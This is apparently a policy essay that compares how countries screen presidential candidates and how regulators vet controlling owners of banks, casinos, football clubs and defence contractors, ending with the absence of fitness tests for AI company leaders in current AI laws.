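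Psychiatrists gave this objection some support in 1964, when the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 of them whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he wasn't. Almost none of them could have examined him, and some of their comments seemed more political than medical. Goldwater sued for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association declared it unethical for members to give a professional opinion on a public figure they haven't examined. A proper assessment would be much better than a magazine survey, but voters on the losing side would still have good reason to ask about the assessor's politics.

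The main reply is that voters see very little of how a candidate behaves in private. Nixon won 49 of the 50 states in 1972, and Americans learned only the following summer that he had taped his White House conversations. Most of what they now know about how he talked and acted in private comes from those tapes. In 1960, Kennedy's campaign falsely denied that he had Addison's disease, a serious hormonal disorder. Former aides often know far more than voters about a candidate's cruelty or dishonesty, but voters can't easily tell an honest warning from a grudge. Voters also have to weigh character against policy with a single vote, so someone who cares about taxes or abortion may notice a candidate's bad character and vote for that candidate anyway.

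This reply is convincing up to a point, but it is a stronger argument for giving voters better information than for taking the decision away from them. The voluntary, public test that Althaus and Baumann have in mind would be consistent with the democratic argument and wouldn't need an amendment, though candidates with the most to hide could decline it.

### Party leaders and primaries

For most of American history, party leaders helped voters make this judgement by picking most of the delegates who chose the presidential candidates. These leaders had often worked with the contenders for years, and they knew who drank, lied or broke promises. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that they kept out popular extremists such as the carmaker Henry Ford, who considered running in the 1920s. Because parties are private associations, they could also reject someone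 for reasons that Congress could not write into law.

The system lost its legitimacy in 1968, when Hubert Humphrey won the Democratic nomination without entering a single primary. The party then rewrote its rules, many states switched to primaries, and from 1972 voters chose most delegates in both parties. Democratic leaders later took back some influence by giving officials and senior party members their own votes at the convention. But since 2018, these "superdelegates" have had no vote on the first ballot unless the result is already certain. A candidate who is famous or rich enough can now win the nomination even if most people who have worked with them are opposed. In Mukunda's terms, primaries let in more unfiltered leaders, both good and bad.

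It's less clear that the old system was good at detecting dark traits. Party leaders mostly wanted someone who could win and would reward them afterwards. They nominated Warren Harding in 1920, and his administration became notorious for corruption. Republican leaders had known Nixon for two decades when the party nominated him in 1968, yet his state of mind as president worried Blair.

Party leaders still have some influence. In July 2024 senior Democrats helped persuade Joe Biden to give up his campaign for re-election after a poor debate, although he had already won the primaries. They were worried about his age and his chances of winning. A party could also require candidates to take a character assessment before joining its primary debates, much as the Democrats required a minimum number of donors in 2019. But a party that did this alone would risk embarrassing its own strongest candidate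 while the other party's candidates went unexamined. A party would be least likely to test a sitting president seeking a second term, because the president usually chooses the party's chair.

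## Countries that examine or certify presidential candidates

In Indonesia, anyone running for president or vice-president, including an incumbent seeking a second term, must have a medical examination at a hospital in Jakarta that includes a personality inventory and psychiatric interviews. Singapore, Algeria and Iran also require an official body to approve candidates before the election, and the Chinese Communist Party vets its officials throughout their careers. The bar on new qualifications for a US president comes from the US Constitution, so it doesn't limit other countries. It's less clear whether any of these checks could stop a dangerous person who already holds power.

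### Indonesia's examination

Indonesia's constitution requires a president to be mentally and physically capable of doing the job. The election law also requires candidates to have a health certificate from a government hospital chosen by the General Elections Commission (KPU). Under the KPU's guidelines for the 2024 election, *Pedoman Teknis Pemeriksaan Kesehatan Bakal Calon Presiden dan Wakil Presiden* (2023), the health ministry recommends three hospitals, the commission picks one, and the hospital's director appoints the examiners. Examiners can't belong to a political party or be a candidate's personal doctor or psychologist.

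The mental examination takes about four and a half hours, far longer than any other part. Candidates fill in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire that psychologists also use on police recruits, and take intelligence tests and other personality tests. Examiners use two of the interviews to screen for psychosis and other major psychiatric disorders. In a third, they ask how the candidate would handle various situations, to test judgement and insight. The guidelines originally included only clinical psychologists on the mental health team. An amendment of 19 October 2023, KPU's *Perubahan atas Keputusan Komisi Pemilihan Umum Nomor 1374 Tahun 2023* (2023), added psychiatrists.

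The MMPI comes closer to a test of dark traits than anything American candidates face. One of its main scales covers "psychopathic deviance", and others identify people who present themselves as implausibly virtuous. But it has no main scale for Machiavellianism or sadism.

The examiners declare each candidate capable or incapable, and a single medical incapacity is enough to fail. The guidelines list personality disorder among the relevant conditions and define it as traits so rigid that they cause distress or impair the person's functioning. A callous person with good self-control and a successful career, the kind Althaus and Baumann worry about most, might not fit that definition. The guidelines also list a "potential" personality disorder, meaning a rigid pattern of behaviour that would cause problems under pressure, which could describe a fair number of politicians. The guidelines set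 no cutoff score for any of the personality tests, so the result depends heavily on the examiners' judgment.

The examining doctors' verdict is final, and a second opinion from other doctors can't overturn it. Before the 2019 election, a commissioner said that Indonesia's election commission (KPU) would ask parties to replace any candidate found unfit, according to The Jakarta Post's *Presidential, VP hopefuls can be replaced if unfit* (2018).

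Voters learn very little about the results. In 2018 the doctors said that at least one candidate had a medical condition within tolerable limits, but they didn't name the candidate or the condition, according to Coconuts' *Presidential/VP candidates pass medical exam*. In 2023 the commission announced that all three pairs had passed but gave no medical details, according to Tempo's *KPU Declares Running Presidential Candidates Pass Medical Check Up*.

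An army hospital examined Indonesia's candidates in 2023, including Prabowo Subianto, then the defence minister, and Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the sitting president's son. An army hospital is less independent of a defence minister than California's psychologists are of a recruit, though there is no sign that the doctors went easy on either man. The Indonesian Doctors' Association, which had helped run the examinations in earlier elections, said in October 2023 that it had not been invited (VOI's *IDI* carried its statement).

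### The exclusion of Abdurrahman Wahid

Only one presidential candidate, Abdurrahman Wahid, appears to have failed the examination. Wahid, a Muslim cleric better known as Gus Dur, became president in 1999, and parliament voted him out in 2001. He wanted to run again in 2004. By then he had suffered several strokes and was nearly blind, according to VOA's *Indonesia's Wahid Files Lawsuit Over Election Disqualification* (2004).

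The rules for that election, in KPU's *Technical Guidance for the Evaluation of the Mental and Physical Competence* (2004), already included the MMPI and an hour of psychiatric interviews. But they defined failure much more precisely for eyesight than for personality. Candidates failed if their distance vision, with glasses, was worse than 6/18, which is the ability to read from six metres what a person with normal sight can read from eighteen. For personality, the English text lists only "suffering from personality complex" as the failing condition. The commission issued these rules on 22 April, a week before Wahid's examination, when he was widely known to be nearly blind.

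The commission ruled that Wahid's health, particularly his poor vision, made him incapable of leading the country, according to The Jakarta Post's *Gus Dur rejects peaceful settlement* (2004). He had already led it for 21 months with very poor sight. The Constitutional Court and the Supreme Court had rejected challenges to the health rule before the doctors announced a result, AFP's *Gus Dur loses appeal against health ruling* (2004) reports. The election supervisors thought the commission's ruling on mandatory examinations was inconsistent with the country's health law (APSN, 2004), but Wahid stayed off the ballot. He accused the commission, the health ministry and the doctors' association of discrimination and sued them for nearly $110 million.

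The evidence that the government was removing a rival is weak, and a crude medical rule seems a likelier explanation for Wahid's exclusion. According to the Carter Center's *2004 Indonesia Election Report*, the president appointed the commissioners after a selection process. They had taken office while Wahid himself was president. His successor, Megawati Sukarnoputri, passed the examination and then lost the election.

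European Union election observers called the health rules unusual by international standards. They recommended that someone independent assess the candidates' health and publish the results, according to Taufiqurrahman (2004) in *Poll watchdog calls for revision of election rules*. This is similar to the public test Althaus and Baumann have in mind.

No candidate is on record as failing the psychological part of Indonesia's examination. This is almost no evidence of how well the examination detects dark traits, because only 23 different people have sought the presidency or vice-presidency in the country's five direct elections. Suppose they were no more likely than other adults to be psychopaths, and the examination caught every psychopath. If 1.2 percent of adults are psychopaths, the estimate from the strictest clinical checklist, there would still be a 76 percent chance that all 23 passed.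 If 4.5 percent are, the estimate across all instruments, the chance would be 35 percent.

### Certificates in Singapore and Algeria

Singapore judges presidential candidates' character without a psychological test. Candidates must satisfy the Presidential Elections Committee that they are people of "integrity, good character and reputation", according to Elections Department Singapore's *Qualifications for the Office of President*. The committee's six members are the heads of the Public Service Commission and the companies regulator, two members of councils that advise the state, and one nominee each from the chief justice and the prime minister. The constitution makes the committee's decision on character final and bars the courts from reviewing it.

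The committee has rejected people mostly for other reasons. Under the current rules, candidates from the private sector must normally have run a company with average shareholders' equity of at least S$500 million. In 2005 the committee rejected Andrew Kuan, a former finance chief at a state industrial developer, because his job hadn't carried enough responsibility. It rejected two businessmen, Salleh Marican and Farid Khan, in 2017 because their companies were too small, and George Goh in 2023 on similar grounds. The rejections in 2005 and 2017 each left a single candidate, so no vote took place in either year.

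The committee turned away the opposition politician J. B. Jeyaretnam in 1993. He had criminal convictions from 1986, which the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for some Singapore cases, described in 1988 as a grievous injustice. The convictions still stood. Whatever weight the committee gave them, his case shows that judging people by their records can mislead, because a damning record may be the fault of the people who compiled it.

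Singapore also screens candidates for the less powerful of its two top offices. The president can veto spending from the country's reserves and some senior appointments, but the prime minister runs the government and needs no certificate of character.

Algeria's election law, *Ordonnance n° 21-01* (Journal officiel de la République algérienne, 2021), requires presidential candidates to submit a medical certificate from sworn doctors. It is one of twenty items in the application, along with a declaration of Muslim faith and proof of military service. Some reports say that candidates must prove their mental health, but the law doesn't mention mental health, name any test or explain what would count as failing. Doctors could consider a candidate's mental state, but the law doesn't require it.

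Algeria's medical certificate probably doesn't stop many people. The law already required one in 2014, when Abdelaziz Bouteflika won a fourth term a year after a stroke that left him in a wheelchair and rarely able to speak in public. Mass protests ended his attempt at a fifth term in 2019. Algeria offers candidates more procedural protection than the other countries covered here. The election authority must give reasons for its decision within seven days, and a rejected candidate has 48 hours to appeal to the Constitutional Court.

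### Iran's Guardian Council

Iran's constitution requires a president to have a good record, be trustworthy and pious, and believe in the principles of the Islamic Republic. The twelve-member Guardian Council decides who qualifies. The Supreme Leader, who outranks the president, appoints six of the members, who are clerics. Parliament elects the other six, who are lawyers, from a list drawn up by the head of the judiciary, whom the Supreme Leader also appoints.

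In 2021 Iran's Guardian Council approved seven of the 592 people who had registered to run for president. Many of the others were never serious candidates, since almost anyone could register. But the council also rejected Ali Larijani, a conservative who had been speaker of parliament for twelve years. That left Ebrahim Raisi as the clear favourite, and he won easily. As head of the judiciary, Raisi had nominated some of the lawyers on the council. Larijani asked the council to publish its reasons, but it didn't do so before the election. Even Ali Khamenei, then the Supreme Leader, said that some rejected candidates had been wronged by false claims about their families, but the council replied that its decision stood.

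Eight years earlier the council had rejected Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president who had shown sympathy for protesters after the disputed election of 2009. He was 78, and the council's spokesman suggested that someone who could work only a few hours a day was unsuitable. Age was probably not the only reason, because Rafsanjani was then chairing the Expediency Council, a senior state body, in a post Khamenei had appointed him to, and he kept that job until he died in 2017.

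The decisions of Iran's Guardian Council sometimes surprise its critics. In 2024 it approved Masoud Pezeshkian, a reformist it had rejected three years before, and he won. The Supreme Leader can also soften its decisions. In 2005 Khamenei asked it to reconsider two reformists, and it let them run. Intervention by the Supreme Leader, who appoints half the council, is the closest thing rejected candidates have to an effective appeal.

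No independent body vets Iran's Supreme Leader. The Assembly of Experts, an elected body of clerics, chooses and can dismiss him, but the Guardian Council, which includes his appointees, decides who may stand for the assembly. He therefore has some influence over who can judge him, much as a founder with voting control elects the company's directors.

### Vetting inside the Chinese Communist Party

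China's vetting is the most thorough. The Communist Party's Organisation Department assesses candidates for several thousand senior posts. Before a promotion, its officials interview the candidate's colleagues, read the personnel file, check declarations about family and property, and ask the party's discipline inspectors for an opinion. For many posts, the party then announces the proposed appointment so that people can object.

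Officials go through this repeatedly over decades, so they are filtered in Mukunda's sense. But the party counts political loyalty as part of good character, so an official who refused to carry out a cruel policy could fail. The process can also miss serious problems. Bo Xilai rose through it to the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, before a court jailed him for life in 2013 for bribery, embezzlement and abuse of power, charges he denied.

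The vetting loses its independence at the top. In 2007 and 2012, several hundred senior officials took part in a straw poll on who should join the Politburo. Before the 2017 party congress, the leadership replaced the poll with private consultations. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the party leader, Xi Jinping, had personally spoken to 57 current and former leaders. It justified the change by alleging that some officials had bought votes in the earlier polls. In 2022, according to Xinhua, Xi headed the group that vetted candidates for the new Central Committee, which then elected him to a third term as party leader.

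The discipline inspectors have brought down other members of the Politburo, but they work under the leadership Xi heads. Of the five countries, only China has AI developers close to the front of the field, so China is where the gap in vetting matters most for the AI scenarios Althaus and Baumann describe.

### What five cases can support

| Country | Who chooses the examiners? | Do they measure personality? | Do they publish reasons? | Can a candidate appeal? |
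|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | The director of a hospital that the election commission picks | Yes, with tests and interviews | Usually only the result | No second medical opinion; Wahid's court challenges failed |
| Singapore | Mostly senior officials, with one nominee of the prime minister | No, they judge the person's record | Not routinely | No |
| Algeria | The law doesn't say who selects the doctors | The law doesn't require it | The candidate receives them | Yes, to the Constitutional Court |
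| Iran | The Supreme Leader, directly or indirectly | No, they judge record, piety and loyalty | Not routinely | Only informally, through the Supreme Leader |
| China | The party leadership | Mainly through colleagues' opinions | No | No independent body hears one |

None of these systems has rejected a sitting leader. Indonesia passed three incumbent presidents, Singapore certified S. R. Nathan for a second term, and Iran's council approved every president who sought re-election. These leaders may all have met the standard, but examiners may also hesitate to fail the most powerful person in the country, or leaders who expected to fail may not have run. A dozen or so incumbents are too few to tell which explanation is right.

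The cases show that a state can require presidential candidates to undergo a psychological examination and can enforce this even against a former president with a large following. The claim that no one can screen a head of state is therefore too strong. Indonesia meets most of the four conditions that make screening effective. Candidates need the certificate, they can fail, and a failure is binding. The examiners are reasonably independent on paper, although an incumbent president has some influence over the wider system.

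The cases don't show that such a test keeps out people with dark traits. The one refusal on medical grounds concerned eyesight, which can be measured numerically. Where the standard was a broad judgement of character, as in Iran, examiners who depended on the leader could easily exclude his rivals. A personality test would carry the same serious risk, but the cases don't prove that vetting makes a country less free. Iran's rulers would probably have found other ways to keep rivals out, and Indonesia has changed presidents peacefully several times while using its examination.

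A better system could combine Indonesia's tests with Algeria's right of appeal and examiners chosen without any candidate's involvement. No country has tried that combination, so its error rate is unknown. The system would also need regular retesting, which Indonesia doesn't do. Because Indonesia's constitution allows only two terms, a president who wins a second one has five more years in office and never has to take the examination again.

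## Industries in which the state vets controlling owners

A controlling owner can pick the directors, but companies in some industries need the state's permission to operate, and the state checks who owns them. These companies include banks, casinos, English football clubs and defence contractors. Lawyers often call the legal checks on their owners "fit and proper" tests, or fitness tests for short. Other shareholders have no say in the result, so an owner with 82 percent of the votes has no advantage over one with 12 percent.

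### Banks

A bank's owner can be tempted to lend depositors' money to his own businesses, so regulators want to approve large shareholders in advance. In Britain, anyone who plans to hold 10 percent or more of a bank's shares or votes must first notify the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. They must notify it again before reaching 20, 30 or 50 percent. A smaller stake also requires notification if it brings significant influence, as Mondaq's *FCA and PRA issue joint guidelines on prudential assessments* explains.

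Buyers must describe their business record, their finances and where the money comes from. A hedge fund or private equity firm that wants 20 percent or more may also have to explain how its earlier purchases of financial companies turned out, according to A&O Shearman's *UK guidance on acquisitions and increases in control*. The regulator then has 60 working days to approve the purchase, approve it with conditions or object. The law requires it to consider the buyer's reputation and finances, the experience of whoever will run the bank, whether the bank will still be able to follow the rules, and any suspicion of money laundering. Reputation means integrity and professional competence, and it is the first criterion in the regulator's guidance, *Prudential assessment of acquisitions and increases in control* (2024).

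The EU's rules are much the same, because Britain wrote its version while it was a member. The directive's list of *Assessment criteria* also begins with reputation. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) decides even for small banks it doesn't supervise directly, and a buyer who fails to give notice may lose the right to vote the shares, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes draft guide on qualifying holding procedures*.

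American law defines control as the power to direct a bank's management or to vote 25 percent of any class of its shares, according to the OCC, which supervises national banks. Large shareholders may have to submit fingerprints along with biographical and financial reports, according to the National Law Review. The Federal Reserve looks at a buyer's finances, competence, experience and integrity. But buyers, who give 60 days' notice, can go ahead if the regulator does nothing in the time the law allows, according to the manual of the FDIC (2024), the federal deposit insurer.

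The American standard is partly predictive. In *Peder B. Sletteland v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1991), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, read the law as letting an agency refuse a purchase that shows "the potential for future problems". In principle, an agency could therefore act on a judgement of someone's character before any harm had occurred.

People who already own a bank are harder for regulators to act against than buyers. British regulators can object to an existing owner on the same grounds as a new one, suspend the owner's voting rights and ask a court to order the sale of the shares. American agencies can ban a controlling shareholder from taking part in a bank's affairs, but they have to prove misconduct that involved dishonesty or a disregard for the bank's safety.

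Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, owned about 30 percent of the banking group Mediolanum through his company Fininvest. In 2013 his conviction for tax fraud became final. The next year the Bank of Italy ordered Fininvest to cut its stake to about 10 percent, but an Italian court annulled the order. In 2016 the ECB treated a merger inside the group as a new acquisition and refused to approve it because of the conviction. In 2024, a year after Berlusconi's death, the EU's Court of Justice annulled that refusal, essentially because he hadn't acquired a new stake. The ECB would have had a much easier case against a new buyer with the same conviction.

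A regulator also has to know who the real owner is. In 1981 the Federal Reserve let a group of Middle Eastern investors buy a bank holding company in Washington, after assurances that the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) would not control it. About ten years later the Federal Reserve alleged that some of the investors had been fronts for BCCI. Regulators in several countries shut BCCI down in July 1991 for large-scale fraud.

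The number of refusals is a poor measure of how strict these regimes are, because buyers who expect a refusal usually withdraw first. Some disputes reach the courts. In *YH v European Central Bank* (2025), the EU's General Court considered the case of a buyer the ECB had opposed. The issues included reputation and professional competence.

### Casinos

Nevada's casino law is stricter, mainly because the state spent decades trying to get organised crime out of the business. Anyone who acquires more than 10 percent of the voting shares in a listed casino company must apply to the Nevada Gaming Commission for a finding of suitability and pay for the investigation. State agents examine the applicant's bank accounts, tax returns, businesses and associates. Applicants must prove their good character, honesty and integrity, and the commission may also consider their "habits", a term broad enough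 to cover much of personality.

People the commission finds unsuitable can't keep their shares. The company must stop paying them dividends, stop letting them vote, and try to buy them out.

Casino companies often write a similar fitness rule into their own charters. In 2012 the board of Wynn Resorts declared its largest shareholder, the Japanese businessman Kazuo Okada, unsuitable. An investigator hired by the company alleged that Okada had made improper payments to gambling officials in the Philippines, which he denied. The company then took back his stake of about 20 percent for a $1.9 billion promissory note, roughly 30 percent less than the shares' market value. Okada, who was in a dispute with the company's founder, Steve Wynn, called the move retaliation. In 2018 the company paid $2.4 billion to settle the case. A fitness rule can force out a very large owner, but the directors who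 applied this one worked with his rival.

### What regulators missed about Steve Wynn

Steve Wynn had held casino licences in Nevada for decades when his company applied to build a resort near Boston. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission investigated him, the company and its other senior figures, and the commission's staff delivered their *Report of Suitability of Applicant Entities and Individual Qualifiers* (December 2013). The commission found him suitable and later awarded his company a licence.

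In January 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported allegations that Wynn had pressured employees into sex over many years. He denied them and said his relationships with female employees had been consensual, according to WHDH's *Wynn Resorts fined $35 million after failing to disclose sexual misconduct claims*. He resigned as chief executive 11 days after the report and sold his stake of about 12 percent the following month.

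Neither state's checks had uncovered the $7.5 million that Wynn paid in 2005 to settle with a woman who said he had forced her to have sex with him. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Wynn Resorts fined $35M in Massachusetts* reports that investigators found Wynn and other executives had failed to disclose the settlement. Massachusetts investigators also concluded that former executives had concealed allegations against him, according to Reuters' *Wynn Resorts keeps Massachusetts gaming license with $35 million fine* (2019). Yet the commission decided that nobody in the organisation had intentionally given it false information in 2013, according to the Charlestown Patriot-Bridge, a local newspaper. Both conclusions could be right if the application never asked directly about private settlements.

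In April 2019 the Massachusetts Gaming Commission let Wynn Resorts keep its licence but fined it $35 million and appointed an independent monitor. The commission blamed "systemic failures" and a "pervasive culture of non-disclosure" in *MGC Issues Decision and Order Regarding Suitability of Wynn Resorts* (2019). Steve Wynn's successor as chief executive, Matt Maddox, had to pay $500,000 himself and accept executive coaching, according to WGBH's *Wynn Resorts Has 30 Days To Pay $35 Million Fine* (2019). No American casino regulator had imposed a bigger fine, according to the International Association of Gaming Regulators' *Record fine imposed on Wynn Resorts by Massachusetts regulator* (2019). WGBH's *Wynn Resorts Pays $35.5 Million Fine* (2019) put the fine at slightly less than two days of the company's revenue.

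Nevada had already fined the company $20 million in February for failing to act on the allegations (GGRAsia, 2019). Later that year, the state began a case against Wynn himself. He argued that Nevada had no authority over someone who had left the industry. The case continued until 2023, when he agreed to pay $10 million and stay out of the state's casino business, without admitting wrongdoing.

Licensing worked poorly as a test of Wynn's character. Two states with unusually wide powers examined him and missed a large settlement for 13 years, until journalists reported the allegations. But the licences probably made the report much more dangerous to his company, which was building a $2.6 billion resort that the commission could have stopped from opening. Few companies face that kind of pressure to part with a founder. It is uncertain how much the pressure contributed to his exit, because several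 powerful men in unlicensed industries lost their jobs over similar allegations that winter, and Wynn didn't have enough votes to protect himself.

### English football clubs

Until recently, English football's leagues ran their own tests for new club owners. The clubs make up the leagues, so existing owners were vetting new ones, who then joined the group that wrote the rules.

A buyer took over Bury football club in 2018 before the English Football League had seen proof that the buyer could fund it, and the league expelled the club in August 2019.

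The Football Governance Act 2025 gave the job of vetting club owners to a state body, the Independent Football Regulator, which covers the top five tiers of the men's game. Since 5 May 2026, nobody may become an owner or officer of a club until the regulator has found them suitable (Lewis Silkin, *The Football Governance Act 2025*, 2026). Under the American banking rule, by contrast, a buyer can go ahead if the regulator does not object.

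The regulator's announcement, *IFR regime to shut out rogue owners*, lists honesty, integrity and financial soundness as the main standards. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, this means checking for criminal convictions and corruption, tracing the source of the money and testing the owner's plans for the club. Transparency International UK (2025), which campaigns against corruption, warned of an "intelligence gap" about how much dirty money is in football. A regulator that relies mainly on what buyers tell it would have the same problem as the Massachusetts regulator.

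Parliament also gave the regulator power over people who already owned clubs. Since December 2025 it has been able to investigate them, but it tests an existing owner only if it has information that gives it grounds for concern. If it finds the owner unsuitable, it can order them to give up the club and can appoint a trustee to arrange the sale. Clubs will also need an operating licence from the 2027/28 season, according to Lewis Silkin's *Football club owners take heed* (2026). The regime is too new to learn much from its refusals, but it shows that a legislature can impose a fitness test on owners who bought their companies without one.

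### Defence contractors

A company that wants to do classified work for the US government needs a facility clearance, and some of its leaders need personal ones. The federal regulation *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR) requires the company to have a record of integrity and lawful conduct. It also requires clearances for the senior management official and the two people in charge of security and insider threats. The senior management official is typically the chief executive, and the chair of the board normally needs a clearance too, according to a briefing by DCSA (2024), the Pentagon agency that handles most of these cases.

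Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the agency can require majority owners and other people with influence over the company to get a security clearance, or it can let the company formally exclude them from access to classified information while they keep any shares, votes and profits. To exclude an owner, the board passes a resolution with prescribed wording, which declares that the person won't need or have this access and doesn't hold a position from which they could "adversely affect" the company's handling of classified contracts.

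This works well enough for a passive investor. It is much less convincing for an owner who elects the board, because the directors have to declare that the person who can replace them has no harmful influence over their work. The agency doesn't have to accept the declaration, but it can't order the owner to sell.

Chief executives can normally be excluded only temporarily, while they wait for a clearance. But the agency processes a parent company and its subsidiary separately. A founder who expected to be denied a clearance might therefore be able to put the secret work in a subsidiary under a cleared manager and have the parent company excluded, if the agency agreed.

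The U.S. government is stricter with foreign owners than with American ones. It can require them to hand most of their voting rights to American citizens with security clearances, under a voting trust or proxy agreement, while they keep the economic value of their shares. The same arrangement could take control away from an American founder, but these rules cover only foreign ownership.

### Elon Musk's clearance

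Musk wrote in February 2025 that he had held a top secret clearance for many years and had other clearances "that themselves are classified", as Marcus reports in *Judge forces Trump administration to tell what security clearance Musk had*. The New York Times had asked the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency for a list of his clearances and sued when the agency refused. That October, federal judge Denise Cote ruled for the newspaper.

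According to the Department of Justice's summary of *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Def. Counterintelligence & Sec. Agency* (2025), Cote noted that Musk had publicly discussed his drug use, the random drug tests NASA required and his contacts with foreign leaders. DCSA considers drug use and foreign contacts when it decides whether to attach conditions to a clearance. Her ruling was about disclosure, and she made no finding on whether he should have a clearance. Musk has said that the tests followed one puff of marijuana on a podcast and never found a trace of drugs or alcohol. According to the department's summary of the later ruling, Cote let the government black out two entries on the list in March 2026 for national security reasons.

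Other reports rely on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that about 400 SpaceX employees had access to secrets that Musk did not. According to Fox Business' summary of that report, *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access to all of SpaceX's top secret*, an internal analysis had found that applying for more access might lead to a refusal or the loss of his existing clearance. His representatives didn't respond to the Journal's request for comment, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Denied Access to SpaceX's Biggest Government Secrets*. The same month, The New York Times' *Elon Musk and SpaceX face federal reviews* described three reviews of whether he and the company had properly reported matters such as his meetings with foreign leaders, though a review does not establish that anyone broke the rules. Musk attacked the coverage on X.

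If the Journal's account is right, the government has screened a controlling owner, and the only consequence was that it kept him from seeing part of his company's work. He still ran the company and chose its directors.

The government could go further and revoke SpaceX's facility clearance, but that would hurt both sides. Federal work brings in roughly a fifth of the company's revenue, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026), and the Pentagon relies on its rockets to launch many of its satellites. After Musk and President Trump fell out in 2025, officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that most were too important to cancel, the Wall Street Journal reported. The government needs SpaceX too much to be fully independent of Musk, even if he has no say over whom it employs.

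### Conduct or personality

The regimes differ most in who has to make the case and in what they can do about someone who already owns the business.

| Industry | When does the check happen? | Who has to make the case? | What can happen to an existing owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British banks | Before a stake reaches 10, 20, 30 or 50% | The regulator | Loss of votes, or a sale by court order |
| US banks | Before a buyer gains control | The regulator | A ban, after proven misconduct |
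| Nevada casinos | When a stake passes 10% | The owner | Loss of votes and dividends, and a forced sale |
| English football clubs | Before someone becomes an owner | The buyer | A forced sale, if the regulator finds them unsuitable |
| US defence contractors | Before the company gets access to secrets | The company and the person seeking clearance | Exclusion from secrets, but no forced sale |

The vetting processes differ much less in what they measure. All of them cover criminal convictions, finances and honesty with officials, and none routinely includes a personality test for owners. Security clearances come closest, since one of the 13 guidelines for clearance decisions covers psychological conditions, and officials with doubts can ask for an evaluation.

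Regulators have good reasons to judge owners by their conduct rather than their personality. A regulator can prove that an applicant hid a debt, and an applicant wrongly accused of hiding one can produce documents in their defence. An applicant whom a psychologist calls callous has much less evidence to use in an appeal. People can also change their conduct to keep a licence, so a conduct test may prevent some harm even if nobody fails it.

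Past conduct also predicts later conduct fairly well. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Personality did worse in *The Efficacy of Violence Prediction* (2010), in which Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid compared tools for predicting violence. The part of the main psychopathy checklist that covers traits such as callousness and manipulation predicted violence by men no better than chance, while the part that covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour did moderately well. The studies they drew on mostly followed prisoners and psychiatric patients, though, and a callous executive can hurt people without violence.

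The figures on financial advisers also support the main objection to relying on past conduct, which is that banning every past offender would not prevent most new misconduct. If the 7 percent of advisers with past misconduct offend at five times the average rate, they account for about 35 percent of new misconduct. The other 65 percent comes from advisers with clean records.

Vetting based on a person's record would probably miss more unfit people among founders. A rich person can settle a complaint before it becomes a lawsuit and pay for silence as part of the deal. Young founders may have hardly any record, and nobody can tell what they would do with far more power from how they treated ten employees. A bad record also isn't always deserved, as Jeyaretnam's convictions in Singapore showed.

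Regulators could reduce this problem without measuring personality by defining conduct more broadly, to include lying to directors, punishing people who complain and humiliating subordinates, even when none of these leads to a conviction. Former colleagues can describe such behavior, and clearance investigators already ask that sort of question. Regulators could also require applicants to disclose every private settlement over misconduct. If Massachusetts had required this of Wynn in 2013, he would have had to reveal the 2005 payment or lie, and lying would have given the commission grounds to remove him regardless of what had happened between him and the woman.

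## Who could impose a test on the leaders of AI companies

Massachusetts could investigate Steve Wynn because state law made his good character a condition of the casino licence. But none of the main AI laws in force by late 2026, and none of the leading bills in the US Congress, sets a fitness test for the people who own or run an AI company.

### What AI laws require instead

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules for the most powerful models, including six US state bills and the EU's code of practice. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks they find. Many also require them to report serious incidents.

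The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law, according to CSIS. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer or make it withdraw a model but cannot reject an owner. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

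New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes slightly closer to vetting owners. A large private developer must tell a new state office who owns 5 percent or more of it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already judges the character of people who want to control a New York bank. The office can fine an AI developer $1,000 a day for not filing the list of owners, but it can't reject an owner.

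The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to file a statement with the Commerce Department each year and pay a fee before it could build or run a frontier model. That resembles a licence, but the registration rules contain no standard that an owner could fail.

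The statement might not name the most powerful owners. Private companies would have to name everyone with at least 5 percent, but publicly traded companies only those with at least 50 percent. If the bill means a share of the equity rather than the votes, SpaceX wouldn't have to name Musk, whose stake is at most 48.4 percent, and Meta wouldn't have to name Zuckerberg. Both men are well known, so leaving them out would do little harm in itself, but the omission suggests the drafters weren't thinking about dual-class shares.

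The bill is stricter about auditors. The biggest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would have to show that its own leaders were independent of the AI industry. The verifier would also assess the developer's "governance policies and practices". A bold verifier might report that a chief executive keeps overruling the safety staff, which would be a limited check on conduct.

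Other proposals also focus on models or procedures. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their systems for federal evaluation before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In 2025 Anthropic proposed that each company name an officer responsible for its safety framework, but didn't suggest assessing that officer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for leaving the government to build most of the institutions that would do the assessing.

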